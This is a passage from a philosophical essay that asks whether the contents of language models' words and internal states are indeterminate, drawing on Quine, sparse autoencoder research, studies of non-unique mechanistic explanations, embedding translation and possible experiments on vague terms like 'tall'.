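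Graham, Horgan and Tienson hold that only conscious experience could exclude the rabbit parts as candidates. If they are right, and language models are not conscious, remote candidates remain for every internal state of a model, so the indeterminacy is global. A model's printed word "rabbit" could still refer to rabbits, as the word does in a book, because conscious people wrote the text it derives from. On Pautz's account, an interpreter would have no starting point for assigning content to a system without any sensory experience.

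If Quine is right, machines pose no special problem, because the permutation argument applies to English sentences no matter who or what produces them. But a model that receives only text, studied in isolation, would give Quine's linguist even less evidence than his speakers do, because she could not observe it responding to things around it, such as a passing rabbit. She would do better to treat its output as English and accept whatever indeterminacy English already has.

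| If this is right | A model's "rabbit" | A model's "bald" |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning requires intentions that models lack | No meaning | No meaning |
| Words inherit their reference from human text | As settled as in human use | At least as vague as in human use |
| Training gives internal states their functions | Sydney-like candidates excluded, rabbit parts perhaps not | Vague, with further gaps where training did not separate the candidates |
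| Only consciousness excludes remote candidates | Internal state globally indeterminate if the model is not conscious | The same, and vague as well |
| Quine's thesis | Globally indeterminate, as for people | The same, and vague as well |

A model's word "bald" has no exact boundary on any view that gives it a meaning, so finding that models treat baldness as vague would not count against any of these views. The views differ on the content of "rabbit", but a model would behave the same way whichever of the rival contents the word had.

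### Whether a model has one set of features

Researchers can measure every number inside a language model, but nobody can measure a brain so completely. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network by its internal steps. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that describes each internal state of a model as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a long list. Training minimizes the error in this description plus a penalty for using many latents at once. A person can often say what a latent responds to, such as mentions of Albert Einstein.

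Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the latents form a unique, complete list of items that do not divide further. They used eight autoencoders for the small model GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

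Completeness was tested by moving latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents reduced the smaller autoencoder's error, so they must have carried information that it lacked. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" with no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. Other latents increased the error because the smaller autoencoder already carried the same information in another form.

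To see whether latents divide further, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 latents of one of the larger autoencoders. It described each latent using about four items from a list of 2,304, and accounted for 55% of the variation among the latents. The latent for Einstein divided into items for science, fame, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and had it pick the matching latent out of five. It picked correctly 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

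Leask and colleagues trace the divisions to the penalty for using many latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Describing a blue square takes two latents from a list of six, with one for each colour and each shape, but only one from a list of nine, with one for each combination. A large autoencoder therefore tends to learn the combinations. They conclude that the right size of list depends on the researcher's purpose, but they are unsure whether a privileged set of features exists that some other method could find. Consistent with this, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

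Having two good lists doesn't make the model's content indeterminate, because rival contents would have to differ in when the representation is correct. "Blue" plus "square" and "blue square" divide the information differently, but they describe the model as representing the same thing. The Einstein example comes closer, because "famous German scientist" applies to Max Planck and "Einstein" doesn't. Researchers could check how the latent responds to passages about Planck. If it responded to Einstein alone, the division into parts would have lost something, and if it responded to both men, "Einstein" would be the wrong label. There would be some reason to suspect indeterminacy only if no such test favoured either description.

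### Whether a network has one explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standard tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of what a network does. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The table shows two ways to compute it.

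| A | B | At least one | Not both | Both of these hold | A alone | B alone | Either of these holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two procedures can give the same final answers through different intermediate steps. To test whether a network uses a given procedure, researchers commonly change the internal state that supposedly stands for an intermediate step and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate procedures this way on a network with two inner layers of three neurons each, and both passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network. They also worked in the other direction, starting from parts of the network that could compute the answer on their own. They found many such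 parts, and the neurons in a given part could be interpreted in several consistent ways.

If two procedures pass the test in different neurons, the network may be carrying out both, in which case both explanations are true. Several readings of the same neurons are more like indeterminacy, because they assign different contents to the same internal states. But this, too, is only the second step of an argument like Quine's. It shows that the facts about outputs and the effects of interventions fit several interpretations. To conclude that no interpretation is the right one, we would also have to show that no other facts matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière would look at the training history, though it may not help here, since training rewarded the network only for its final answer.

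The experiment's small scale also limits what it can show about language models. A network of a few neurons gives an explanation much less structure to fit, and its inputs do not stand for anything outside it, so the question of reference does not arise. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. They suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that predict and control a network's behaviour, adopt stricter tests, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that there is a well-defined sense in which an explanation fits a model. That could be true even if several explanations fit equally well.

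### Matching two models without a dictionary

An embedding model turns a passage of text into a single vector, and different models give the same passage quite different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating one model's vectors into another's without any examples of matching vectors. The method converts both models' vectors into a shared form, and from there into either model's form. It is trained to return a vector to where it started after translation into the other model's form and back, and to make vectors from the two models indistinguishable in the shared form. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aims for the same kind of alignment with linear transformations, a simpler class of operations.

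The task resembles radical translation with even less evidence, since the translator can neither question a speaker nor see what the speaker is responding to, such as a running rabbit. Such a method can match the right passages only if the relations among the vectors in one model closely resemble those in the other and are not too symmetrical. If reflecting all the vectors of one model left their pattern unchanged, as swapping i and −i does in mathematics, there would be no basis for choosing between two translations.

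A match of this kind is evidence that the two models organize text in the same way, which is unsurprising if they learned from similar human writing. But it does not determine what either model's vectors refer to. If an interpreter permuted the referents for both models in the same way, for example by taking vectors for passages about London to be about Sydney, the translation between the models would work exactly as before. The match is therefore a reason to interpret the two models alike, but not to prefer one shared interpretation to another.

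### What judgements of borderline cases could show

Experiments like those on people's use of "tall" are easy to repeat with language models, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time when researchers ask whether a man of 179 cm is tall. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, with the amount of randomness set by a number called the temperature, so the 60% could have several explanations. The model might treat the case as uncertain, or it might be reproducing the proportion of people in its training text who would say "yes", which is a kind of imitation that training for next-token prediction rewards. The inheritance accounts therefore predict close agreement with human answers, but such agreement is weak evidence about any concept inside the model.

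Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, so the model will normally give the same answer to the same question every time. To get evidence comparable to the changes McCloskey and Glucksberg found in their students' answers over a month, researchers would have to vary the wording of the question or the examples that come before it. If irrelevant details changed the model's answer for 179 cm but not for 200 cm, its use of "tall" would be unstable in the same region as people's.

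Field's account of how a person regards an indeterminate question suggests a better test. Researchers could ask a model, in separate conversations, how confident it is that a man of 179 cm is tall and how confident it is that he is not. A total well below 100% would suggest that the model treats the question as having no answer. Researchers should not force a choice between "yes" and "no", because the probabilities of the two answers would then add up to 100% even if the model did treat the question that way. They would also have to check that the model was not just repeating what philosophers have written about vagueness.

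A similar experiment could look for indeterminacy left by training. Researchers could train a small model on data in which two quantities always rise and fall together, then test it on cases in which they don't. Even if the model consistently followed one quantity in the new cases, on a theory that derives content from past selection this would not show that its internal state had stood for that quantity all along. Similarly, physicists' later preference for proper mass does not show what Newton meant by "mass".
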